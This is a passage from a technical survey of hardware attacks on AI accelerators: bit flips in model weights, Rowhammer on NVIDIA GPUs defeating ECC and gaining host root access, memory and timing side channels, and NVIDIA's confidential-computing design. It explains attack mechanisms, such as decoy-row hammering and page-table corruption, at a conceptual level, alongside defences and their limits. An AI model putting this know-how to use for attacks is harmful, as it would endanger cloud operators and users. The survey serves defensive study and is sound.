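| AlexNet, small photographs | 101 | 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

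The bit flips reduced robustness by 60% to 73%, removing 81% to 89% of what TRADES had added over the undefended models. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator who checked only those images would probably notice nothing.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of resistance are separate, since the defence worked as intended until the weights changed. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because Ghavami and colleagues simulated the flips and assumed an attacker who knew every weight, could flip exactly the bits they wanted and could also disturb the input images. Their robustness score is estimated from the gap between a model's two most likely labels, so the table doesn't show how often disturbed images would fool each model. All four models were also small by the standards of the time.

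### Rounding and certified guarantees

The rounding attack by Jin and colleagues broke certificates for both simple linear classifiers and neural networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that most certification methods still assume exact arithmetic, and proposes a fix for one family of these methods.

A Lipschitz constant is a ceiling on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a model scores its preferred label higher than the runner-up by a gap g, and this gap can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, no disturbance of size ε or less can change the label if

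*g > Kε.*

Now suppose that rounding can shift the gap by up to r. The computed gap at the original input may be too large by r, and the gap that the machine computes for a disturbed input may be too small by r. A safe test has to allow for both:

*g > Kε + 2r.*

The published method follows this logic in more detail. It keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and separately bounds the rounding error at every input within ε of the original. The new check rejected every input for which the researchers had found a certificate that failed in floating point. It also slightly reduced the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified, with a larger reduction for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

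The same repair doesn't work for hardware faults. Researchers can calculate r in advance because rounding follows published rules, but a flipped exponent bit doesn't follow those rules. To cover the 16-bit example above, r would have to allow for an error of more than 32,000 in a single weight, and practically no input would pass the test.

### Large language models

Experiments since 2025 suggest that even billions of weights give a language model little protection against deliberately chosen bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit could reduce accuracy to near zero in several language models, at more than one numerical precision. The critical bits were spread across many layers and types of parameter, and flips found using one task also harmed performance on others.

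Storing weights as integers does not guarantee protection either. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing bit-flip faults, summarises an attack called GenBFA. In that attack, flipping three bits reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, from 67.3% to zero.

The number of bit flips needed depends on the attacker's goal. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model's answers wrong but keeps them sounding natural. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped sharply at 20 flips with 8-bit integer weights and at 40 with 4-bit floating-point weights. The attackers needed only two sample questions to find effective bits to flip.

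Attackers can also flip bits to make a model less available. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that one to four flips made language models generate text up to the maximum length on more than 90% of prompts. An operator would pay for the extra computation, and other users might have to wait.

These counts measure how fragile a stored model is, but they don't establish that an attacker could flip those bits in an accelerator's memory. The random trials on OPT-125M were simulations. *BitFlipScope* classes GenBFA as a software-based attack and contrasts it with a study that used Rowhammer on computer memory. The Rowhammer attack required between 2 and 24 flips across 11 network designs, including much smaller networks such as ResNet and MobileNet. Physical experiments on GPUs, such as GPUHammer, are better evidence on whether such flips are possible in practice.

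### Defences inside the model

One of the simplest defences is to cap the values that pass between layers, so that an enormous weight can't dominate the result. Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU functions in a trained image classifier, AlexNet, with a version that never outputs more than 6. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47% to 3%, but accuracy also fell, from 57% to 40%. Setting a separate cap for each layer, at the highest value seen in normal use, preserved the accuracy and left about 5% of parameters vulnerable. The same method left 12% vulnerable in VGG16.

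Stutz and colleagues trained models to tolerate faults. They kept every weight within a narrow range, which forces a model to spread its decisions over more weights. They also injected bit errors, either random or chosen by a simulated attacker, at each training step. For the ten-class photographs, training against chosen errors raised the ordinary error rate from 4.9% to 5.5%, but lowered the error rate under 320 chosen bit flips from 91% to 26%.

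The protection failed as the number of flips grew. At 640 flips, the same model was wrong on 77% of images. On TinyImageNet, a harder image set, another model trained this way was wrong 38% of the time without faults, 61% with 160 flips and 98% with 240. When Stutz and colleagues trained against random errors in the inputs and intermediate results as well as the weights, the error rate without faults rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

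Measured protection also depends on the attack used to test it. With 320 flips, an older attack made a model with restricted weights misclassify 25% of images, while the attack that Stutz and colleagues designed reached 61% on the same kind of model. They also describe a network with one-bit weights that its designers had needed 541 flips to break. Those designers and another colleague then adapted the attack to force images towards a chosen label, and needed only 35. A published flip count therefore reflects the best attack so far, and a later attack may need fewer flips.

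Checksums take a different approach and look for changes in the stored weights. The computer calculates a short summary of the weights before deployment and compares it with a fresh one during use. Velčický and colleagues review two such schemes, and give these figures for a network called ResNet-18:

| Scheme | Changes detected | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 96.1% | under 1% | 5.6 KB |
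| HASHTAG | 100% | 0.01% | 1.8 KB |

These overheads are tiny, but RADAR has to keep some of its data in secure memory on the chip. Velčický and colleagues say that an attacker who can reach the checksum can defeat the scheme with one additional fault. The system must also respond once it detects a fault, for example by reloading a clean copy of the model. Any answer the model gives between the fault and the next check may be wrong.

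Velčický and colleagues' defence, DeepNcode, stores each weight in a longer code so that changing one valid weight into another takes several bit flips. In the usual 4-bit format, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111, so one flip turns −1 into 7. DeepNcode's 7-bit code stores them as 1000110 and 0111001, which differ in every position. This code takes 75% more memory, and the shortest code for 8-bit weights takes 50% more. Decoding a small network took about 37% as long as running it once, though an operator could decode less often than once per run. The model needs no retraining and keeps its accuracy.

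The paper calculates that attacks on protected models need on average about 7 times as many bit flips with 4-bit weights and 11 to 12 times as many with 8-bit weights. But these figures come from taking attacks on unprotected models and counting the flips needed to make the same weight changes in the new code. The attacker did not get to search again for changes that need fewer flips under that code. The paper's list of codes suggests that this matters. Changing −1 to 7 takes seven flips, but changing it to 6, almost as large an error, takes only three. The code guarantees that any change takes at least three flips, and an attacker who knows the code might not need many more.

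DeepNcode also works only if the attacker cannot alter the decoding program. Velčický and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because small embedded devices usually keep programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. They measured the decoding time on an ordinary Intel processor, so the time on a GPU or TPU is still unknown.

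## How Rowhammer research tested the memory protection of GPUs

Most of the bit flips in the previous section happened in simulations. In 2025 and 2026, five research projects (GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach and GPUThor) caused bit flips in the memory of real NVIDIA cards. The early work tested the assumption that Rowhammer would not work on graphics memory. GPUThor then tested NVIDIA's advice that ECC would stop the attack.

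### How reading one row changes another

GPU memory, like a computer's main memory, is DRAM, in which each cell holds one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory must regularly refresh every row of cells. GDDR6, the type of graphics memory on all the cards where these attacks succeeded, refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

A memory chip consists of banks, each with tens of thousands of rows. To read one cell, the chip has to activate its whole row, and each activation makes cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program activates a row many thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. Page tables don't prevent this, because the program reads only rows that it has permission to read.

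Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb because its cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first bit flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4, and 4,800 in low-power LPDDR4.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which circuits inside the memory chip detect rows that a program activates unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. But these circuits can track only a few rows at once. An attacker can use up that capacity by also activating decoy rows, so that the circuits miss the row causing the damage. Researchers defeated TRR this way on DDR4 in 2020.

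GPUs looked harder to attack for several reasons. An attacker has to know which addresses share a bank, and NVIDIA hides the physical layout even from privileged software. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as on a CPU, which limits how fast a program can activate rows. The refresh period is also shorter; the researchers measured it at about 22 milliseconds. Nobody outside the industry knew how TRR worked in GDDR6.

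The researchers overcame these obstacles. They worked out the layout from timing, because switching between two rows in the same bank takes slightly longer than other reads. Individual reads are slow, but a GPU can run thousands of threads at once. Using parallel threads raised the rate to nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period, about five times the single-thread rate. The researchers then timed their accesses to match the refreshes, which made the decoys work consistently against TRR.

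### What error-correcting code can and cannot repair

GDDR6 workstation cards have ECC, but leave it off by default because it uses memory and slows the card down. A small example, the extended Hamming code, shows what this kind of protection can do. It stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word, and check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The memory controller sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

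- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7;
- the overall check covers all eight positions.

The data 1011 becomes the word 01100110. When the controller reads the word back, it adds the numbers of any checks that fail among 1, 2 and 4. If exactly one of the first seven bits has flipped, the sum is its position. The overall check distinguishes one flip, which makes the total number of ones odd, from two flips, which leave it even.

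| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Sum of failed checks | Number of ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | 0 | 4 | Returns 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 | Repairs position 5 and returns 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 01111010 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 5 | Changes position 7 and returns 1100 |

The three flips look like a single flip at position 7, so the controller flips that bit, which was correct. This leaves four wrong bits, and the program receives 1100 instead of 1011. The controller also records the event as a successful correction. ECC of this kind is reliable only if three flips almost never occur in the same word.

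### GPUHammer and the advice to switch on ECC

GPUHammer attacked a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, while ECC was off. Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks and found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank.

The researchers tested bit flips on five image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50. They targeted the top exponent bit of 16-bit weights, where a change does the most harm. A single flip reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker has to take turns with the victim on the same GPU and get the victim's weights stored in a memory cell prone to flipping.

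The researchers told NVIDIA in January 2025, and NVIDIA published a security notice that July. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the notice as stating that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* (TechSpot) reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from seven product families. ECC was optional, and many owners had left it off, but NVIDIA now recommended it as the main defence. On an A6000, ECC slows machine-learning inference by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory.

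The advice fitted the evidence at the time, because the eight flips were all in different rows and ECC would have repaired each of them. But Lin and colleagues had assumed that ECC was off and left attacks on protected cards for future work. Nobody had shown that ECC would protect against an attack that produced many more flips. Researchers had already bypassed ECC on DDR3 and DDR4 computer memory, which gave reason to doubt that it would.

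### From wrong answers to control of the host

*GPUHammer* did not show whether the A6000 it tested was unusually vulnerable. For *GDDRHammer* in 2026, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA cards from the Ampere generation and its successor, Ada. Nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable with ECC off.

They also produced far more flips by hammering the rows on both sides of a victim. This was difficult because the row physically next to a weak cell could be up to seven row numbers away. Hammering both sides carelessly gave fewer flips than hammering one, because TRR detected it more often. Once they had worked out the layout and timing, they averaged 129 flips per bank. GPUHammer had averaged two, after a search that Hu and colleagues estimated at about 30 hours.

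With more flips to choose from, attackers could target page tables instead of model weights. A page-table entry contains the number of a physical page, and changing one bit of that number makes the program's address lead to a different page. If that page holds another page table, the attacker's program can edit its own permissions and reach any data in GPU memory. The entry also records whether an address is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so the attacker can edit that field to try to reach the host's memory too.

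Many hosts have a defence against this, the input–output memory-management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of host memory that a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge, another 2026 attack, took control of the host with the IOMMU off, while GPUBreach did so with it on. NVIDIA's driver keeps some of its data in host memory that the GPU can write to, and it relies on that data being correct. Lin and colleagues corrupted this data, which made the driver write to memory it should not. The attacking program started with ordinary user permissions and ended with a root shell, which gives full control of the host.

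The table below gives the results on the A6000. The figures for bit flips come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which compares the earlier attacks with its own.

| Attack | Flips per bank | ECC | IOMMU | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | Off | Not part of the attack | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all host memory |
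| GeForge | 2.2 | Off | Off | Gained control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Off | On | Opened a root shell on the host |

The figure of 94.8 for GDDRHammer is lower than the 129 in Hu and colleagues' own paper, but both are many times higher than GPUHammer's, so the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

GPUBreach also showed that an attacker can destroy a model's accuracy without changing its weights. The researchers changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory, and accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero. The checksums described in the previous section would not catch this attack because they check only the weights.

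Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Switching on ECC, as NVIDIA already advised, still stopped all four attacks.

### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

All the earlier GPU attacks activated decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the victim, which wasted much of the available time. CPU attacks had already avoided this by concentrating their activations on the rows next to the victim. That method had not worked on GPUs, because a GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one activation. GPUThor found a form of request that the GPU does not merge. It also found signs that TRR on these cards acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that it acted in every one.

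These findings let Lin and colleagues activate the attacking row up to 110,000 times per refresh period, 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer, which must therefore have managed about 17,000. On the four cards they tested, the most sensitive cells needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip. GPUHammer was only just strong enough to flip the weakest cells, which probably explains why it found so few flips and made the memory look more robust than it was.

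The researchers tested one card of each of four Ampere workstation models. They hammered four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off:

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | 16-byte words with two flips | 16-byte words with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
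| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

The table counts flips in 16-byte words because ECC probably protects data in units of that size. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, but the researchers infer from how it behaves that the cards store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

A rough calculation shows why more flips are so damaging to ECC. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* words, the expected number of pairs that share a word is

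*n(n − 1) / 2N.*

An A6000 bank has 65,536 rows of 2 kilobytes, or about 8.4 million words. GPUHammer's two flips per bank have about a 1 in 8.4 million chance of landing in the same word. GPUThor averaged 14,311 flips per bank, for which the formula predicts about 12 pairs of flips in the same word, and it found about 13. Ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many pairs, so a defence that looked almost perfect against GPUHammer could fail against a stronger attack on the same hardware.

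Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. Across four memory banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one three-bit flip that ECC miscorrected, leaving a wrong value. The two types of error caused different kinds of harm.

When one of these cards detects an error it can't repair, it stops every program running on it and needs a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Recovery typically takes 20 minutes in cloud systems, so the card would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The memory also replaces each damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The attack used up a bank's spares on the A6000 within 18 hours, and the card marked itself as faulty, which would entitle its owner to ask for a replacement.

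**Control of the host after a detected error.** After ECC detects an error, programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 changed bits that could redirect a page table. With ECC on but the IOMMU off, the researchers gained root access to the host in less than a millisecond, before the card responded to the error.

The triple flip caused a silent error that did not stop the card, so the attacker had no deadline. Lin and colleagues used this flip in an adapted version of the GPUBreach attack and gained root access to the host with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. This is the most serious result but has the least evidence, since it depends on a single triple flip in four banks. Finding usable errors took about four days, and gaining control of the memory then took less than two minutes.

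A privilege-escalation attack worked on all four cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, in about a minute each, but with ECC off. The researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave them no way to switch it on. Press reports differ on how many cards the researchers took over. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack gained root access on all four models with ECC on, which the paper does not support.

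Lin and colleagues counted 387 double flips and two triple flips with ECC off, to estimate the errors ECC would have to handle. The Next Web wrongly reports these as errors that got past ECC. The Hacker News correctly limits the ECC result to the A6000, but gives a smaller count of 11 detected errors and one silent error, from one memory bank in one day.

With ECC on, the A5000 would probably fare worse than the A6000, since it had almost six times as many double flips and the only triple flips in the first test. The researchers estimate that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes, but nobody has published a test of the A5000 with ECC on.

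### What NVIDIA advises now

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, summarises the guidance for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now with a correctly configured IOMMU as well. It also recommends data-centre products where users need more assurance, a review of how users share GPUs, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG warns that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself", and that a driver update alone will not fully solve a hardware problem.

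Adding the IOMMU should help a good deal, because it blocks the published route from a detected error to the host, and detected errors were far more common than silent ones. According to OSG, NVIDIA claims that the IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the attack that used the triple flip worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also doesn't stop an attacker from crashing the card or changing data inside GPU memory.

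Administrators can detect an attack in progress by monitoring corrected errors, which surge during hammering. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a triple flip does not cause the card to retire the row. An administrator might therefore see signs of hammering but be unable to tell whether any data had changed.

The researchers also advise against sharing one card between customers who do not trust each other. A more complete fix would need new hardware, such as stronger error-correcting codes that can repair several bit flips, or memory that counts how often each row is activated. Stronger codes would use more memory and bandwidth, and nobody has yet worked out the overhead of many of the other proposed defences on a GPU.

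Lin and colleagues are due to present GPUThor at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in The Hague, from 15 to 19 November 2026. The Next Web reports that the code will be released on 15 November. The release will help other researchers run the ECC test on the three cards that have not had it, and will also help attackers adapt the method.

### Who and what is exposed

All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU, which someone who only sends questions to a hosted chatbot cannot normally do. The people most exposed are cloud customers who take turns on a card with strangers, and anyone who runs untrusted software, such as a package from the internet, on their own card. The attack on the ECC-protected A6000 showed that an ordinary program can take over the host. It assumed a machine with only one tenant, so it did not show that one cloud customer can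 read another's data on a shared card with ECC on.

There is no public evidence that criminals have used these attacks. TechSpot reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, and the results for the later attacks come from researchers' experiments. This is mildly reassuring, though a victim would find it hard to notice a silent error.

Vulnerability also varies widely between cards. The same GPUHammer pattern produced 658 flips on the A5000 but about 20 on each of the other three. Because the researchers had only one card of each model, they could not tell whether A5000s are generally more vulnerable or this one was unusual.

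It is also unclear how far the result extends within the Ampere generation. The GPUThor paper says that every GDDR6 card it tested from one Ampere chip family showed bit flips, but its appendix lists two cards from that family, the A10 and the laptop version of the RTX 3080, with none. The researchers also found no flips on several Ada cards, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. These tests covered only one gigabyte of memory per card. Lin and colleagues say the cards may be immune, or may have a different form of TRR that takes a more sophisticated attack to bypass.

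### Data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory

The largest AI models mostly run on GPUs with HBM instead of GDDR6, which have been studied much less. GPUThor lists one tested card with HBM, the A30, which showed no flips in the gigabyte that the researchers hammered. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reported no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version. GPUThor's list includes neither the H100 nor any Blackwell data-centre GPU, and GDDRHammer covered only Ampere and Ada cards.

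Rowhammer can also flip bits in HBM. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests that did so in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, though those tests used a reprogrammable chip to control the memory directly, which is easier than attacking it through a GPU. GPUThor reached 110,000 activations on GDDR6. If an attacker could reach a similar number on an HBM card, the card's safety would depend on TRR and the other defences. The failed attempt on the A30 suggests that those defences can stop this attack, at least on the part of the card that was tested.

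The GPUThor paper reports no bit flips of any kind on the A100, an earlier data-centre GPU. The A100's ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, however, so it would probably not prevent a takeover if an attacker could cause one. Crashing the whole card would be harder, because the A100 can confine a detected error to the program that triggered it. According to The Next Web, the news site BleepingComputer reported that GPUThor's privilege escalation can still work on the A100, but the paper supports this only on the condition that an attacker can cause a triple flip.

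No published test supports The Hacker News's 2025 claim that the H100 and the RTX 5090 are not affected by Rowhammer because they have on-die ECC, which repairs errors inside the memory chip. Researchers have since flipped bits in DDR5 computer memory that has on-die ECC. GPUBreach also interprets NVIDIA's 2025 notice as suggesting that cards from Ampere to Blackwell may be affected. On-die ECC probably makes an attack harder, but no one has published a Rowhammer test on an H100 that would show how much harder.

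## Whether accelerators keep models and data secret

The strongest Rowhammer attacks let a program read someone else's memory, but only after it had changed bits to gain access. An accelerator can also leak secrets while working normally. A program may find data that an earlier program left behind, or time its own work to learn what a neighbouring program is doing. Someone near the machine may measure its power use or electromagnetic radiation. Confidential computing, which NVIDIA offers on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, blocks some of these leaks, but it relies on parts that customers cannot inspect.

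### Data left in memory between programs

GPU programs run in groups of threads, and each group keeps its intermediate results in fast on-chip storage called local memory. When one program finishes, the GPU gives the same memory to the next. If neither the hardware nor the driver clears it first, the next program can read what the previous one wrote.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs let one program read data that another had left in local memory. An attacker only needs to run ordinary programs on a shared GPU through a standard programming interface such as OpenCL. To test for the leak, the researchers had one program fill local memory with known marker values, while another read local memory without writing to it first and looked for those values. Matrix software often keeps parts of its data in local memory while multiplying them, so the leftover data can be useful to an attacker.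 The researchers also used the leak to eavesdrop on a language model's responses.

Earlier academic work had already found that NVIDIA GPUs leaked data between programs through several kinds of memory, including local memory, and even between virtual machines. Operating systems routinely clear a computer's main memory before another program can use it, so a programmer could easily expect a GPU to do the same. A result from January 2024 may no longer hold for a GPU whose maker has since added a step to clear its memory, but anyone who can run programs on a card can repeat the marker test.

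### Timing on shared hardware

Two programs that use the same cache or memory channel slow each other down, so one can time its own reads to detect when the other is working and for how long. For example, a read might take 300 nanoseconds when the other program is idle and 400 when it is busy. A neural network's layers produce a recognisable pattern of long and short bursts of activity, so these timings usually reveal a model's structure. They reveal data only if the amount of work depends on the data.

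When a GPU is divided into instances, they still share some parts, as the analysis of Grace Hopper in an earlier section found. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that worked out how the GPU caches address translations and used this to challenge the isolation of NVIDIA's instances. They also cite a 2024 study of attacks through GPU caches.

A related leak comes from the way chips save power. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, 2025) describes this leak in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a set of matrix-multiplication circuits inside Xeon server processors. The work was done at North Carolina State University and covered in ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data*. The processor switches off parts of AMX when they are idle, a technique called power gating, and a multiplication takes longer if the processor has to switch them back on first.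 The delay therefore shows whether anything has used AMX recently.

How long AMX is idle can expose training data because some models vary how much work they do based on private values, such as their confidence in an answer. A model tends to be more confident on examples from its training data, so it may stop early on those and leave AMX idle for longer. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, timing can also reveal which sub-networks it used.

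The researchers told ITPro that they could monitor the accelerator with a program that needed no special permissions. They used this to determine whether a given item had been in the training set. An attacker must already have the item to test it, so the attack does not extract unknown training data. But if a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, confirming that somebody's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

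Kalyanapu also reports using the delay to leak data in a Spectre attack, which makes a processor access memory that a program isn't allowed to read. At the reported rate of 0.067 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take a little over an hour and leaking one megabyte would take almost four years, so the attack threatens keys much more than model weights.

The researchers tested AMX, an accelerator built into the CPU, on a fourth-generation Xeon, though ITPro presented the flaw as one in machine-learning accelerators generally. One of the researchers said that almost every major company uses power gating in its CPUs. This is a good reason to test other chips, but it doesn't show that a customer sharing a GPU or TPU could measure the delay. The researchers expect a hardware redesign to take years. A defence in the operating system could come sooner, but it would reduce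 speed and use more energy.

### Power and electromagnetic signals

A circuit uses power when its wires change value, and how many change depends on the data. Suppose a multiplier starts from 0000 and uses one unit of power for each bit that becomes 1. An attacker knows that the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and wants to know whether the secret weight is 3 or 5.

| Weight | Products in binary | Units of power |
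|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0011, 0110, 1001 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0101, 1010, 1111 | 2, 2, 4 |

If the measurements are 2, 2 and 4, the weight is 5. Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker needs many more of them and picks the weight whose predictions fit best. An accelerator's many parallel multipliers blur the signal further.

Changing currents also produce electromagnetic radiation, so an attacker may not have to touch the power supply. *Graphics Peeping Unit*, a 2022 study cited by Gu and colleagues, used electromagnetic signals from GPUs to eavesdrop on neighbouring users. Eavesdropping on a GPU's activity requires much less detail than reading a model's weights, so this result is stronger evidence of a risk to users' privacy than of a whole model leaking this way.

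### TPUs in devices and in data centres

Islam and colleagues found that researchers have studied TPUs less than GPUs. Results from edge devices are weak evidence about Google's data-centre chips, because the owner of an edge device can put a probe next to the chip and repeat a measurement thousands of times. Even so, the weight-extraction attempt that Lee and colleagues describe did not fully succeed.

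A customer who rents a data-centre TPU reaches it over a network, so they can't put a probe beside it. The remaining leaks are timing and leftover data. A timing study of Google's TPUs should probably start with the SparseCores, because their instruction times vary with the data. Google's staff, or anyone else with physical access, would have the same opportunities as the owner of an edge device.

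### How confidential computing works on Hopper and Blackwell

Confidential computing has to protect a customer even from the machine's operator. The operator controls the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and assigns hardware to them. On the CPU, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's system extends this protection to the GPU and can't work without the CPU's protection.

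*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives the company's detailed account of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is an outside group's detailed reconstruction of how the H100 works. The group revised that study as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* for the MLSys conference in 2026, so agreement between its two papers is not independent confirmation.

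The root of trust is a secret identity key that NVIDIA burns into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA issues a certificate for this key. A chain of certificates connects that certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate, which a customer has to accept as genuine.

When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. Gu and colleagues give the order from a post by an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum. On some boards a separate Microchip controller comes first. The Foundation Security Processor follows, then the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU, and finally the Secure Processor, which handles much of the work of confidential computing. The GPU also measures its firmware by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes. It combines the measurements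 with its fused secret to make the key that will sign its reports:

*attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements).*

The GPU's firewall now hides most of its control registers from the host and blocks the host from a protected region, which can take up about 90% of GPU memory.

Next, the driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU create a shared secret using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even from someone who can read every message between them. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six with the Secure Processor. The other 32 are for eight copy engines, which move data, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel programs (8 × 2 × 2).

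The next step is attestation, in which a verifier that can run inside the virtual machine obtains five certificates linking the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, so that a malicious driver can't supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the GPU's signed report, which can hold up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values that NVIDIA publishes and signs. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready.

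Data can now cross PCIe. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the sender encrypts each message and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both sides can reach and that the host can read too. The encryption takes a key K, a message P and a number n that increases with every message, and produces a ciphertext C and a tag T:

*(C, T) = Encrypt(K, n, P).*

The receiver keeps its own count of n. If an attacker alters C, the tag no longer matches. If the attacker resends an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's count has changed. Encrypting the same message twice also produces different ciphertexts, because n changes each time.

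The GPU decrypts the data into the protected region and computes on the unencrypted data there. When the customer leaves, it wipes its memory and deletes its keys before anyone else can use the GPU. This protects against leaks like *LeftoverLocals*, provided the wiping works.

Hopper and Blackwell differ most when a model needs several GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) state that Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic between GPUs. The company's white paper states that Blackwell can encrypt both, but the release notes from the same month still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with encrypted links between its GPUs.

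Other features have arrived slowly. NVIDIA's white paper describes a direct encrypted PCIe link that Blackwell can use instead of bounce buffers. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still relied on the buffers as of driver version 590, and that Linux first supported the direct link in February 2026. The white paper also lists automatic replacement of encryption keys as a feature of NVIDIA's software, but the release notes list it as unsupported on Blackwell and in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where customers have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

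### What the design trusts without checking

Every security design has to trust something. This one trusts the following parts:

- **The GPU's package.** The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM and relies on access control to keep others out. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package to probe it difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which is a sensible judgement but not a test. NVIDIA does encrypt memory traffic on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory sits outside the GPU.
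- **NVIDIA's firmware.** The GPU checks who signed it, and most of the code is closed to customers.
- **NVIDIA's certificates and services.** The company issues the GPU's identity, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the approved measurements.
- **The CPU and the confidential virtual machine.** The virtual machine holds the customer's data and has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it has no need to break the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works on flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections.
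- **The manufactured chip.** A valid certificate shows that NVIDIA gave the chip its key, but can't show that the circuits match their design.

Some descriptions of the system leave out these conditions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* states that the hardware protects prompts and weights whenever they are in GPU memory. That fairly summarizes the design's aim against a hostile hypervisor, but it does not cover someone who opens the package.

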